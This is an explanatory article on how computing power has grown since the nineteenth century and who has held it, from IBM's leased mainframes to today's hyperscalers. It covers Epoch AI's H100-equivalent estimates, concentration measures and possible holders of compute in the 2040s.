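# The growth of computing power and who might hold it in the 2040s

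## What compute is and what it means to hold it

Computing power, or compute, means both the capacity of machines to carry out calculations and the amount of calculation they do. It has grown by many orders of magnitude since the early twentieth century. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) attributes much of the past decade's progress in AI to a steep rise in the compute that developers use to train neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots. Spending on AI chips and data centres is close to $1 trillion a year, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

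People who doubt that the firms holding most computing power today will still hold most of it in the 2040s can point to Google, which was founded in 1998 and became the largest owner of AI compute in under thirty years. They think the leaders of the 2040s may be firms that are tiny today or do not exist yet.

### Units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measure a quantity of work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure the rate at which a machine does it. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on competition between states over AI, calculates that a machine running at one petaFLOP/s, or 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds). The quantity suits a single job, such as training one model, but the rate suits a machine or a fleet of machines,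 so the rate is the relevant measure of how much compute someone holds.

Price-performance is the computing power that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which means a doubling roughly every two and a half years. Spending and price-performance multiply, so a buyer who spends 70% more than last year gets about 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2 times as much new compute.

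Measuring all the world's AI chips in FLOP/s gives unwieldy numbers, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100, an Nvidia processor, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second, so 20 million H100e, roughly the world total at the end of 2025, have a combined peak of about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

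These rates are theoretical. Chips also differ in memory and software reliability, and Epoch AI warns that an H100e of one make may do more or less useful work than an H100e of another. The database covers only dedicated AI chips from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), so it leaves out other compute such as laptops, phones and ordinary servers.

The other common unit is the gigawatt (GW), a billion watts of electric power. People measure those watts at different points, which explains some of the gaps between published totals. An H100 has a power rating of 700 watts. Using figures disclosed by CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, Epoch AI calculates about 1,472 watts per chip when servers and networking are included. Cooling and other building loads add more. In January 2026 The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026)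 reported that the chips in Epoch AI's database needed over 10 GW. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, has about 30 GW of AI data-centre capacity at the start of the same year. Epoch AI's power figures normally count chip ratings alone, and a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much. Doubling the 10 GW and scaling it from 15 million H100e to the later total of 20 million gives about 27 GW, which closes most of the gap.

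### Why the unit matters

China has about 5% of the world's AI compute in 2026 measured in H100-equivalents, and about 11.5% measured in gigawatts, according to Europe 2031. Both figures describe the same chips. China's share is larger in gigawatts because Chinese hardware uses more electricity per operation.

China has 11.5% of the power and 5% of the operations, while everyone else has 88.5% of the power and 95% of the operations. Dividing China's ratio of power to operations by everyone else's shows that China uses about 2.5 times as much power per H100e. Hardware comparisons give similar figures. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that Huawei's system uses 2.3 times as many watts per operation as Nvidia's, and *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the factor at 2.6. The match is partly luck, since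 these are comparisons of two systems and China's fleet also includes several kinds of Nvidia chips.

Gigawatts are the right unit for planning a power grid, but H100-equivalents are better for comparing who can do the most computing. Epoch AI's default count of Chinese compute leaves out smuggled chips, however. It estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Against a world total of 20 million, these would add between 1.5 and 8 percentage points to China's share. At the top of that range, they would affect China's share more than the choice of unit does.

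Growth rates also depend on the unit. OpenAI had 0.2 GW of data-centre power when 2023 ended, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW a year after that, so its power roughly tripled each year. Measured in H100e, the company's chip fleet roughly quadrupled each year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), because newer chips do more computation per watt.

### Stock and yearly additions

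The stock of compute is everything in existence at a given date, and additions are what buyers acquire over a year. The stock can be counted as chips sold or as chips running, and the totals differ because chips take time to install. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. A firm running 2 million H100e would have 10% of the total sold, or 17% of the lower estimate of the total running.

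The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. When the stock grows that fast, earlier holdings become a much smaller part of the total, and a newcomer can gain share much faster than in a slow market. For example, a firm that starts with no chips and buys 30% of a year's additions ends the year with 20% of the stock if the stock triples, but only 6% if it grows by a quarter.

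Chips also wear out or become uneconomic. Epoch AI puts their typical life at three to six years. Hardly any chip now in service will still be running in the 2040s, so any advantage today's owners still have then will have to consist of money, sites, customers and skill.

### Owning, using, controlling and hosting

The owner of compute holds title to the chips, and the user has work running on them. Whoever controls the compute can decide whose work runs and can switch the machines off. The host provides the place where the machines stand.

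One party often owns, hosts, controls and uses the same compute, but different parties can do each. In one hypothetical arrangement, a leasing company buys 100,000 chips and puts them in a property firm's building. A cloud company runs the machines under a long contract, assigns them to customers and can cut any customer off. It currently rents all of them to a single AI developer. The leasing company owns the compute, the property firm hosts it, the cloud company controls it and the developer uses it, so all four could truthfully mention the same 100,000 chips in a press release.

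Oracle reportedly buys all the chips at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI. Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, and Epoch AI knows of no ownership stake held by OpenAI. Epoch AI lists rented chips under the cloud company that rents them out when it counts owners, and under the developer when it counts users. It attributes ownership informally. Some data centres belong jointly to a technology company and outside investors, and Epoch AI advises against reading its figures as a statement of a company's assets.

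Who uses compute can change far more quickly than who owns it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e. The contract gave another developer the use of all that compute without a sale.

Control matters most when a company from one country runs a data centre in another. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) separates legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to run the systems. A country can have the first without much of the second. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, counting a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided its cloud services. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total investment value, which suggests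 that they run the big ones. Host governments have a legal claim over these sites because they are on their territory, and the US government may also have one because American companies run them. The 48% is a rough figure, since it uses investment to estimate computing capacity and relies on public announcements up to the third quarter of 2024. The researchers also could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total value.

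### Concentration and turnover

Concentration is how far a few holders account for the total, whoever they are. The simplest measure is the combined share of the five largest. It hides how the five compare with one another, which is why economists also use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every holder's percentage share:

HHI = s<sub>1</sub>² + s<sub>2</sub>² + … + s<sub>n</sub>²

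If one holder has all the compute, the index is 100² = 10,000. If five firms have 16% each and twenty small ones have 1% each, the top five hold 80% and the index is 5 × 256 + 20 × 1 = 1,300. If instead one firm has 60%, four have 5% each and the twenty small ones are unchanged, the top five still hold 80%, but the index is 3,600 + 100 + 20 = 3,720.

Turnover is how far other firms replace the holders at the top. It can be high while concentration stays exactly where it was, as with these five invented firms:

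| Firm | Share in 2025 | Share in 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 20% |
| D | 10% | 30% |
| E | 0% | 40% |
| **Top two** | **70% (A, B)** | **70% (E, D)** |
| **HHI** | **3,000** | **3,000** |

Firm E is a newcomer that has taken first place, B has gone, and both measures of concentration are the same as before. The reverse can happen too:

| Firm | Share in 2025 | Share in 2045 |
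|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 60% |
| B | 25% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 10% |
| D | 15% | 6% |
| E | 10% | 4% |
| **Top two** | **55% (A, B)** | **80% (A, B)** |
| **HHI** | **2,250** | **4,152** |

Here concentration has risen sharply, but the holders' ranking has not changed. So a good argument that compute will stay in few hands is not, on its own, a reason to think the holders will stay the same. Nor is the rise of a newcomer, on its own, a reason to think compute will spread out.

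Published figures can blur the difference between how concentrated compute is and which companies hold it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Because that series follows five named companies, the figure would fall if a sixth overtook them all, even if compute were as concentrated as before. Mergers raise a different problem. SpaceX has bought xAI, and whether to count SpaceX as a new holder or as xAI under a new name is a matter of convention.

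### What it takes to gain share

A firm's share rises only when its compute grows faster than the total. Its new share is its old share multiplied by its own growth factor and divided by the world's. Epoch AI works through a case in which two developers start with 20% between them and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples:

20% × 4 ÷ 3 = 26.7% after one year

At that pace their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Soon afterwards it would exceed 100%, so the gap in growth rates has to close before then. When total compute triples every year, a firm that triples its own compute only keeps the same share, and one that doubles it loses a third of its share every year.

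Over two decades, the gaps in growth rates can be much smaller. A newcomer that starts with 0.1% of the world's compute and wants 20% after twenty years has to multiply its share by 200, so its compute has to grow about 30% faster than the world's every year (1.3<sup>20</sup> ≈ 190). Starting from 1%, about 16% faster is enough. A leader can also lose its place without ever shrinking. If the world's stock grew by 50% a year for twenty years, it would end up about 3,300 times as large, and a firm whose share fell from 25% to 2.5% would own about 330 times as much compute as it did at the start.

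## How computing power has grown since the nineteenth century

Arithmetic is a task that both a Victorian clerk and a modern computer can do, so it allows a comparison between them. The economist Nordhaus (2007) started from arithmetic in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* and built a single series from pencil and paper in 1850 to the computers of 2006, using data on 253 devices.

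### How Nordhaus built the series

The unit is the speed of calculation by hand. Someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds has a computing power of one. Before the Second World War almost every commercial machine could only add, so for those years Nordhaus mainly compared addition times. Later machines needed a fuller measure that took account of memory and of word length, which is the size of number a machine handles in one step. One formula he used comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec:

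computing power = (6 + log<sub>2</sub>(memory) + word length ÷ 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

The first bracket is an estimate of how much information the machine handles in one operation. The second is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. That average is about 16 seconds for the person above.

For computers from the Second World War until about 1975, Nordhaus used a similar formula, by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, that also counts the time a machine spends reading data and writing results. For later computers he relied on benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs that testers time on each machine. One from 2000 includes file compression, chess and fluid dynamics.

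A series that joins several measures end to end can drift, so Nordhaus checked his series against simple arithmetic. A Dell personal computer did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. Moravec's formula converts these results to a speed 470 billion times that of hand calculation, which is close to the 410 billion that the joined series gives for the same machine.

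To get from speed to cost, he assumed that each machine cost 10% of its price a year in interest and another 10% in depreciation, and was used for 2,000 hours a year. He then added operating costs. Before operating costs, a $1,000 machine would cost $200 a year, or ten cents an hour. He adjusted the results for inflation using the US GDP price index. In a second version, he divided by wages instead to show how much computing an hour's pay would buy.

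Between 1850 and 2006, computing power per machine rose about 2 trillion-fold, computing power per dollar 7 trillion-fold, and computing power per hour of wages 73 trillion-fold. The wage figure is the largest because wages rose about ten times as much as prices. The source paper's abstract gives a slightly wider range, from 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion.

Nordhaus warns of large errors before 1945, when estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three, though these errors are small compared with the trillionfold growth over the whole series. He also thinks the series understates progress, because it is based only on tasks that the machines of each period could do. It therefore leaves out the value of new abilities, such as simulating subatomic particles, which no one could have bought at any price in 1900.

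### The break in the 1940s

The series bends sharply. Nordhaus's best statistical estimate of the date is 1944, although nearby years fit the data about as well. The table shows his median machine for each period and the technologies then in use.

| Period | Speed (by hand = 1) | Cycles per second | Main technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 0.2 | Gears and levers |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | 0.75 | Gears, some with electric motors |
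| 1940–1949 | 1,670 | 25,000 | Relays, valves |
| 1950–1959 | 118,000 | 180,000 | Valves, first transistors |
| 1960–1969 | 2.9 million | 1 million | Transistors |
| 1970–1979 | 75 million | 5.6 million | Transistors, first microprocessors |
| 1980–1989 | 150 million | 8 million | Microprocessors |
| 1990–1999 | 40 billion | 182 million | Microprocessors |
| 2000–2006 | 839 billion | 1.8 billion | Microprocessors |

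Before the war, the world's stock of mechanical computing power grew quickly because there were many more machines, though each machine got only a little faster. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk with its calculator could do in a minute and a half what took nine minutes by hand. By Nordhaus's count, manufacturers had made about 8,200 calculating devices by 1900 and about 910,000 by 1920.

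After the war the cost of a computation fell by 37% a year until 1980 and by 64% a year from then on. These are logarithmic rates, which differ a good deal from ordinary percentages when growth is fast. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 by the rate gives the doubling time:

0.693 ÷ 0.64 = 1.08 years

After 1980, the amount of computing a dollar could buy doubled every 13 months, an ordinary growth rate of about 90% a year. Growth was slower in the decade from 1975, when the logarithmic rate was only about 22%. Nordhaus could not determine when that slowdown began or what caused it.

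### From relays to Moore's law

Much of the gain came from better switches. A computer does arithmetic by opening and closing large numbers of them, so its speed depends on how fast they work and how many it has. In a relay, an electromagnet moves a piece of metal to close a circuit. A valve, or vacuum tube, controls a current with no moving parts, which is why cycle speeds jumped in the 1940s. But valves are bulky and hot, and they burn out. Transistors do the same job in a small piece of solid material. Engineers then learned to make many transistors on one chip, and by 1971 they could fit a whole processor on a single chip.

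In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors in a given area of chip had doubled every year since the invention of the integrated circuit. Ten years later he expected somewhat slower growth. Today people usually state Moore's law as a doubling every 18 to 24 months.

Moore's law describes how many components fit on a chip. It does not directly describe speed or cost, and the three can change at different rates. Nordhaus points out that computing had been getting cheaper rapidly for two decades before Moore wrote. He also finds that between 1982 and 2001 computer performance grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law would imply.

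Smaller transistors used to bring a second benefit, which engineers call Dennard scaling. A chip's power use depended on its area rather than on how many transistors it held, so a manufacturer could double the transistors without making the chip hotter. Dennard scaling stopped in about 2004, and clock speeds, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, stalled soon afterwards because faster chips would have overheated.

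Chipmakers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores speed up work that can be split into parts, but they do little for work whose steps must run in order. Graphics processors (GPUs) run far more calculations at once because they were built to draw video images, which takes a huge number of similar calculations. Training a neural network needs the same kind of arithmetic, so AI researchers began using GPUs in about 2010. Google designed its TPUs for machine learning from the start.

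### The slowdown after 2015

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, carried Nordhaus's approach forward to 2022. They matched benchmark scores for ordinary processors (CPUs) to the prices of the chips, then did the same for GPUs with data from Epoch AI. They report their results in base-10 logarithms, which look like small percentages. Converted to ordinary growth, the computing power that a dollar buys rose each year by:

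| Period | CPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 57% | no data |
| 2005–2015 | 23% | 39% (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 21% |

The 3% figure is probably too low. It averages four benchmarks, and on one of them, which times single jobs in decimal arithmetic, computing became more expensive after 2015. The other three average about 9% a year. Coyle and Hampton mention demand from AI and the pandemic's chip shortages as possible reasons for higher prices, although the slowdown began before the pandemic. Their benchmark scores also come mostly from high-end servers, so the results may not apply to the typical computer.

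How far GPUs made up for the slowdown depends on their share of the world's computing. Coyle and Hampton had no figures for that share, so they tried several assumptions. If it started at 1% in 2006 and grew by 10% a year, computing power per dollar rose by about 4% a year between 2015 and 2022. If the share grew by 30% a year, computing power per dollar rose by 21% a year.

People who argue over whether Moore's law has ended often mean different things by it. Coyle and Hampton cite several researchers who think physical limits are slowing the growth in transistor numbers, and they accept that such limits exist. The speed gains from Dennard scaling have certainly ended. But the broader expectation that computing will keep getting cheaper has held up much better, at least for work that suits parallel chips. Some people now talk of Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, under which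 GPU performance doubles about every 13 months. Performance per dollar has grown more slowly than that, because the better GPUs also cost more.

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several long-run datasets and finds a similar but earlier slowdown. Over the previous quarter of a century, computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years, or 78% a year. The cheapest hardware of 2011 to 2017 was on course for a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years, or 15% to 26% a year. The long-run datasets agree fairly well with Nordhaus on the decades since the 1940s, but some of them draw on the same figures from Moravec, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

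Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), well above the historical 30%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's successor to the H100 generation. The faster growth is not yet a settled trend, because the estimate covers only three years and one big change of generation.

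### Four growth rates

Besides performance per dollar, people quote growth rates for the largest machine, the largest training run and the total stock of computing power. These rates differ so much that confusing one with another makes a forecast badly wrong within a few years.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI |
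| Largest machine (one data centre) | 3.3× | 7 months | since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Largest training runs | 5× | 5.2 months | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Total stock of AI chips | 3.3× | 7 months | since 2022 | Epoch AI |

The performance of the largest computers can grow faster than performance per dollar because their owners can also spend more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they opened between 2019 and early 2025. Performance grew 2.5 times a year, as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6 times a year. Hardware cost grew 1.9 times a year, so performance per dollar rose about 30% a year, in line with the historical rate. The dataset includes only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but it is less likely to miss the largest systems because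 they are the hardest to hide.

Nordhaus reports that the performance of the world's top supercomputer grew 87% a year between 1993 and 2006. The record for one data centre has grown much faster recently, from about 80,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in August 2024 to 1.5 million at xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Even the largest data centre at the end of 2025, with 470,000 H100e, accounted for only a little over 2% of all the AI chips sold by then.

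A training run is measured by its total computation, so developers can make it larger by using more or better chips or by running the same chips for longer. Growth from longer runs ends when developers are unwilling to wait any longer. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At their theoretical 8-bit peak, 200,000 H100s would perform that much computation in about two weeks, but real runs fall well short of the peak and take longer. The rate of 5× a year is less certain for recent models because Epoch AI has little data on the leading closed models after early 2025.

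The total stock is the rate that matters most for shares of the world's compute, and it is easy to confuse with the rate at which purchases grow. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023, Epoch AI finds. If purchases keep growing at a steady rate, the growth of the stock drifts towards that rate. Call the stock at the end of 2024 one unit. It tripled in 2025, so buyers added two units. If they add 2.5 times as much in 2026, that makes five more, and the stock goes from three units to eight:

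8 ÷ 3 = 2.7 times in a year

This ignores retired chips. It fits a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which says compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The same entry estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, so measuring peak chip speed can leave out a large part of what users gain.

### Where the growth of 2025 came from

Hyperscalers' spending rose about 70% in 2025. If price-performance had improved by its historical 30%, buyers would have added about 2.2 times as much compute as in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that they added 2.7 times as much, which is 22% more than the historical trend implies.

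Faster growth in spending on chips does not seem to explain the gap. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about $120 billion of AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, after inflation, a rise of 63%. That is slightly less than the 70% rise in a few companies' total capital expenditure, which also includes buildings and power equipment.

Price-performance is a better candidate. With spending up 63%, buyers would need about 66% more compute per dollar to reach 2.7 times (1.63 × 1.66 = 2.7). The 30% is a long-run average, and 2025 was very unusual. Blackwell chips went from 6% of spending in 2024 to 66% in 2025, while the H100 and the closely related H200 fell from 64% to 10%. Buyers also spent less on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, with about a third of the H100's performance per dollar.

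Epoch AI calculates that the chips bought in 2025 had 91% better performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. Spending on chips was also 1.63 times as high, so the chips bought in 2025 added about 3.1 times as much computing power as those bought the year before.

| Spending | Performance per dollar | New compute, 2025 against 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.70× (hyperscaler capex) | 1.30× (historical rate) | 2.2× |
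| 1.70× (hyperscaler capex) | 1.49× (rate since 2023) | 2.5× |
| 1.63× (AI chips only) | 1.91× (2025 purchases against 2024's) | 3.1× |
| **Epoch AI's estimate** | | **2.7×** |

The difference between 3.1 and 2.7 may come from the choice of unit. The performance-per-dollar series multiplies a chip's peak rate by the length of the numbers it works on, whereas H100e compare 8-bit rates. A new chip that is much faster at 4-bit arithmetic but little faster at 8-bit would raise performance per dollar and barely change the H100e figure. Epoch AI also uses one representative price for most chips, although actual prices vary between customers. Installation delays do not account for the difference, since moving both years back by three months raises the 3.1 to 3.3.

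Some of the improvement was available to only two companies. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 made up about 7% of spending on AI chips in 2025 but about 18% of the performance. These figures somewhat overstate the chips' advantage, because they use what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit. But Google and Amazon do save money by using their own chips. A better Nvidia chip benefits every customer who can get it and need not change shares of the world's compute, whereas a firm with a good chip of its own can gain share without spending more than its rivals.

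## Who held the world's computers from the 1950s to the 2010s

Governments paid for most of the earliest computers. The US Army commissioned ENIAC, completed in 1945, to calculate artillery tables. The US Census Bureau received the first UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, in 1951. IBM built 19 copies of its first large scientific computer, the 701, mostly for the armed forces, weapons laboratories and aircraft makers. Later in the 1950s it supplied the computers for SAGE, an American air-defence network of about two dozen control centres, most of which had two computers each.

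The United States had a few hundred computers in the mid-1950s and several thousand by 1960. Such counts are the usual figures for the decade, but they are a poor guide to who held the capacity because they treat slow and fast machines alike. The median machine in Nordhaus's data was about 70 times faster in the 1950s than in the 1940s. IBM delivered nearly 2,000 of its small 650 model, many to companies and universities, so private customers probably had most of the computers by 1960. The armed forces may still have had most of the capacity, since they had the biggest machines.

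### IBM's leased mainframes

A mainframe is a large central computer that serves a whole organisation. At first IBM leased its machines by the month and refused to sell them. IBM owned the computers, while customers kept them in their own buildings and chose what to run on them. A 1956 settlement with the US Justice Department required IBM to offer its machines for sale as well. In the 1960s leasing companies bought them and rented them out for less than IBM charged, so an insurer could use a mainframe that IBM had made and a leasing company owned.

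Today's cloud companies also rent out machines they own, but they have much more control over them than IBM had. A cloud company can switch a machine from one customer to another in moments, whereas IBM had to send a lorry to move it.

Historians usually put IBM's share of general-purpose computers in the 1960s and 1970s at about 70% by value. The figure covers machines IBM made, whoever owned them, so it overstates how much computing power IBM itself held. It also depends on which machines are counted. In the antitrust case that ran from 1969 to 1982, the government counted only complete general-purpose systems, while IBM counted a much wider range of equipment and arrived at a much lower share.

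*Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) traces IBM's lead mainly to its sales force, which knew what customers needed and had a strong say in which research projects became products. IBM was rarely first with a new technology, but it was very good at adopting other firms' inventions. In 1964 it launched the System/360, a family of compatible computers, although every manager of an existing IBM computer line opposed it. Customers could move to a larger machine and keep their software, which also made it expensive to leave IBM. The System/360 line brought in more revenue than any other computer product line for over two decades.

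### How IBM lost its position

A rival with a better mainframe struggled to sell it, because buyers would have had to rewrite their programs and retrain their staff. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999), in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, studied thirty years of the industry and concluded that the important competition was between platforms rather than firms. A platform is a set of parts that work together, such as a type of processor, an operating system and the programs written for them. Once many buyers have invested in a platform, its leading supplier is hard to displace.

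Successful challengers used what Bresnahan and Greenstein call indirect entry. A young platform first served a new group of users, then grew and entered the older platform's market. In 1965 Digital Equipment Corporation began selling the PDP-8 minicomputer for $18,000. The cheapest System/360 cost $2,700 a month to rent, so a laboratory could buy a PDP-8 for less than seven months' rent. Personal computers reached individuals in the same way a decade later. By the early 1990s companies could connect personal computers to small servers and take work off their mainframes, and IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993.

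If the pattern recurs, the firms that displace today's largest holders of compute will start by taking on work that existing data centres handle badly, rather than by building better versions of them.

IBM anticipated the personal computer and entered the market in 1981 through a separate division. Its machine used a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft, and both companies could sell the same products to IBM's rivals. Bresnahan and colleagues report that this became a $4 billion business, which on its own would have been the world's third-largest computer company. But other firms made compatible machines, IBM lost its influence over the PC's technical standards, and in 2005 it sold the business to Lenovo.

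People often say that IBM's mistake was to leave the valuable parts to Intel and Microsoft. Bresnahan and colleagues reject that explanation, as well as the opposite one, that IBM was stuck in the past and cared too much about hardware. They think its managers were capable and understood the new market. Their own explanation is that some assets belong to a firm as a whole, so its divisions have to share them even when they need different things. IBM's reputation was one of these assets:

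- Mainframe customers wanted reliability and close support, and IBM had a name for systems that only it controlled. Buyers of personal computers wanted new models quickly and standards that any firm could use.
- The PC division gained from IBM's good name at first. As it sold more PCs to mainframe customers, they began to take faults in a PC as a sign of trouble at IBM generally.
- The mainframe managers therefore had good reason to interfere with the PC business. No pay scheme could make both sets of managers care only about the value of the whole firm.
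- IBM ended the conflict by giving the mainframe side control, and it then ran the PC business to suit mainframes.

Economists call this a diseconomy of scope, when two businesses do worse together than they would apart. It is a good answer to the claim that a rich leader can always buy its way into the next market, because IBM had the money, the skill and enough warning. But the evidence is only two cases, IBM and Microsoft's response to the internet. The leader ran into trouble in both, so they cannot show how often leaders fail, and IBM had come through earlier changes of technology very well.

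Scholars disagree about how much antitrust action contributed. The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969 for monopolising the market in general-purpose computers. That June, IBM announced that it would unbundle its software, charging separately for programs previously included in the price of the hardware. Independent software firms no longer had to compete with programs that seemed free. IBM may have acted because of the lawsuit, because software was becoming expensive to write, or both.

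A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, says that Congress and the Justice Department pursued an active anti-IBM policy, and presents this as an example of America undermining its own leading companies. The legal scholar Tim Wu, who advised President Biden on competition, also sees such cases as a form of industrial policy, but he thinks they helped the industry.

The dates suggest that any effect on the PC business was mostly indirect. The government dropped its case in January 1982, five months after the IBM PC went on sale, so IBM lost control of the PC's standards after the suit had ended. But IBM designed the PC while the case was running, and thirteen years of litigation may have made it more cautious. Unbundling also encouraged the independent software trade that personal computers came to depend on.

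### Capacity spreads to millions of owners

Minicomputers and personal computers also gave the world's computing capacity far more owners. By about 2008 roughly a billion personal computers were in use. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated how much computing machines of each kind could do between 1986 and 2007. They used a simple sum:

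capacity = number of devices × performance of each device, added up over all types

Hilbert and López allowed for the older, slower machines still in service each year. They measured performance in instructions per second because that was the measure for which they could find statistics. They consider their computing estimates less solid than their estimates for storage and communication.

People can direct general-purpose computers to whatever task they like. Together, these computers could carry out 3.0 × 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second in 1986 and 6.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> in 2007, about 21,000 times as many. Hilbert and López (2012) give the growth rate as 61% a year in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*. The 58% in the abstract of the 2011 paper is the growth per person.

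The table gives each device type's share of this capacity. "Installed" capacity is what the machines could compute if they ran all the time. "In use" capacity counts only the hours when people used them.

| Device | Installed, 1986 | Installed, 2007 | In use, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 33% | 66% | 52% |
| Game consoles | 9% | 25% | 20% |
| Mobile phones and handheld organisers | none | 6% | 13% |
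| Servers and mainframes | 17% | 3% | 11% |
| Supercomputers | under 0.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Pocket calculators | 41% | 0.03% | about 0% |

Naik (2014), in research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reverses the installed shares of supercomputers and calculators, giving 0.03% for supercomputers. That figure cannot be right, because supercomputers made up 4% of the capacity in use, and the capacity in use was at least 5.8% of the installed total. Supercomputers in use therefore made up at least 0.2% of all installed capacity (4% × 5.8%).

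The choice between installed capacity and capacity in use matters even more for 1986. Servers and mainframes had only 17% of the installed capacity but 89% of the capacity in use, because mainframes ran for hours every day while calculators sat unused most of the time. The public held most of the world's general-purpose computing capacity in 1986 if we count what was installed, but large organisations did nearly all the computing if we count what was in use. The measure of use is rough, since it counts a computer as fully used even when its owner is only looking at the screen.

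### What it meant that households held most of the capacity

Hilbert and López counted devices but did not record who owned them, so the claim that households held most of the capacity is an inference. It is fairly safe for 2007, when consoles and phones made up 31% of installed capacity and individuals owned nearly all of them. Personal computers made up another 66%, and households needed to own only about 29% of that capacity to hold a majority of the total.

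No company could have held a large share of the total at that time. A firm that owned every server and mainframe in the world in 2007 would have had 3% of installed general-purpose capacity, or 11% of the capacity in use. By contrast, five companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025.

Part of that contrast arises because Hilbert and López counted phones and consoles, whereas Epoch AI leaves them out of its total. Since 2020 Apple's phones have had a built-in AI circuit that can do about 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. A billion such phones could together do about 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second, a quarter of the combined peak of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. They could not replace a data centre, because they have little memory, slow connections and small batteries. Households may still hold a good deal of the world's raw computing capacity, but they hold almost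 none of the kind that trains large AI models.

Households had little influence over computing in 2007, despite owning all this capacity. Each owner used their machine for small jobs and left it idle most of the time. Hilbert and López estimate that people used only 6% to 9% of installed capacity. People rarely combined their machines. One exception was Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, which passed one petaFLOP/s in 2007, largely because owners of PlayStation 3 consoles joined.

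Microsoft and Intel had the most power over personal computing. They controlled the platform but owned very few of the machines. Forecasting who will hold compute in the 2040s is therefore not quite the same as forecasting who will have power over computing.

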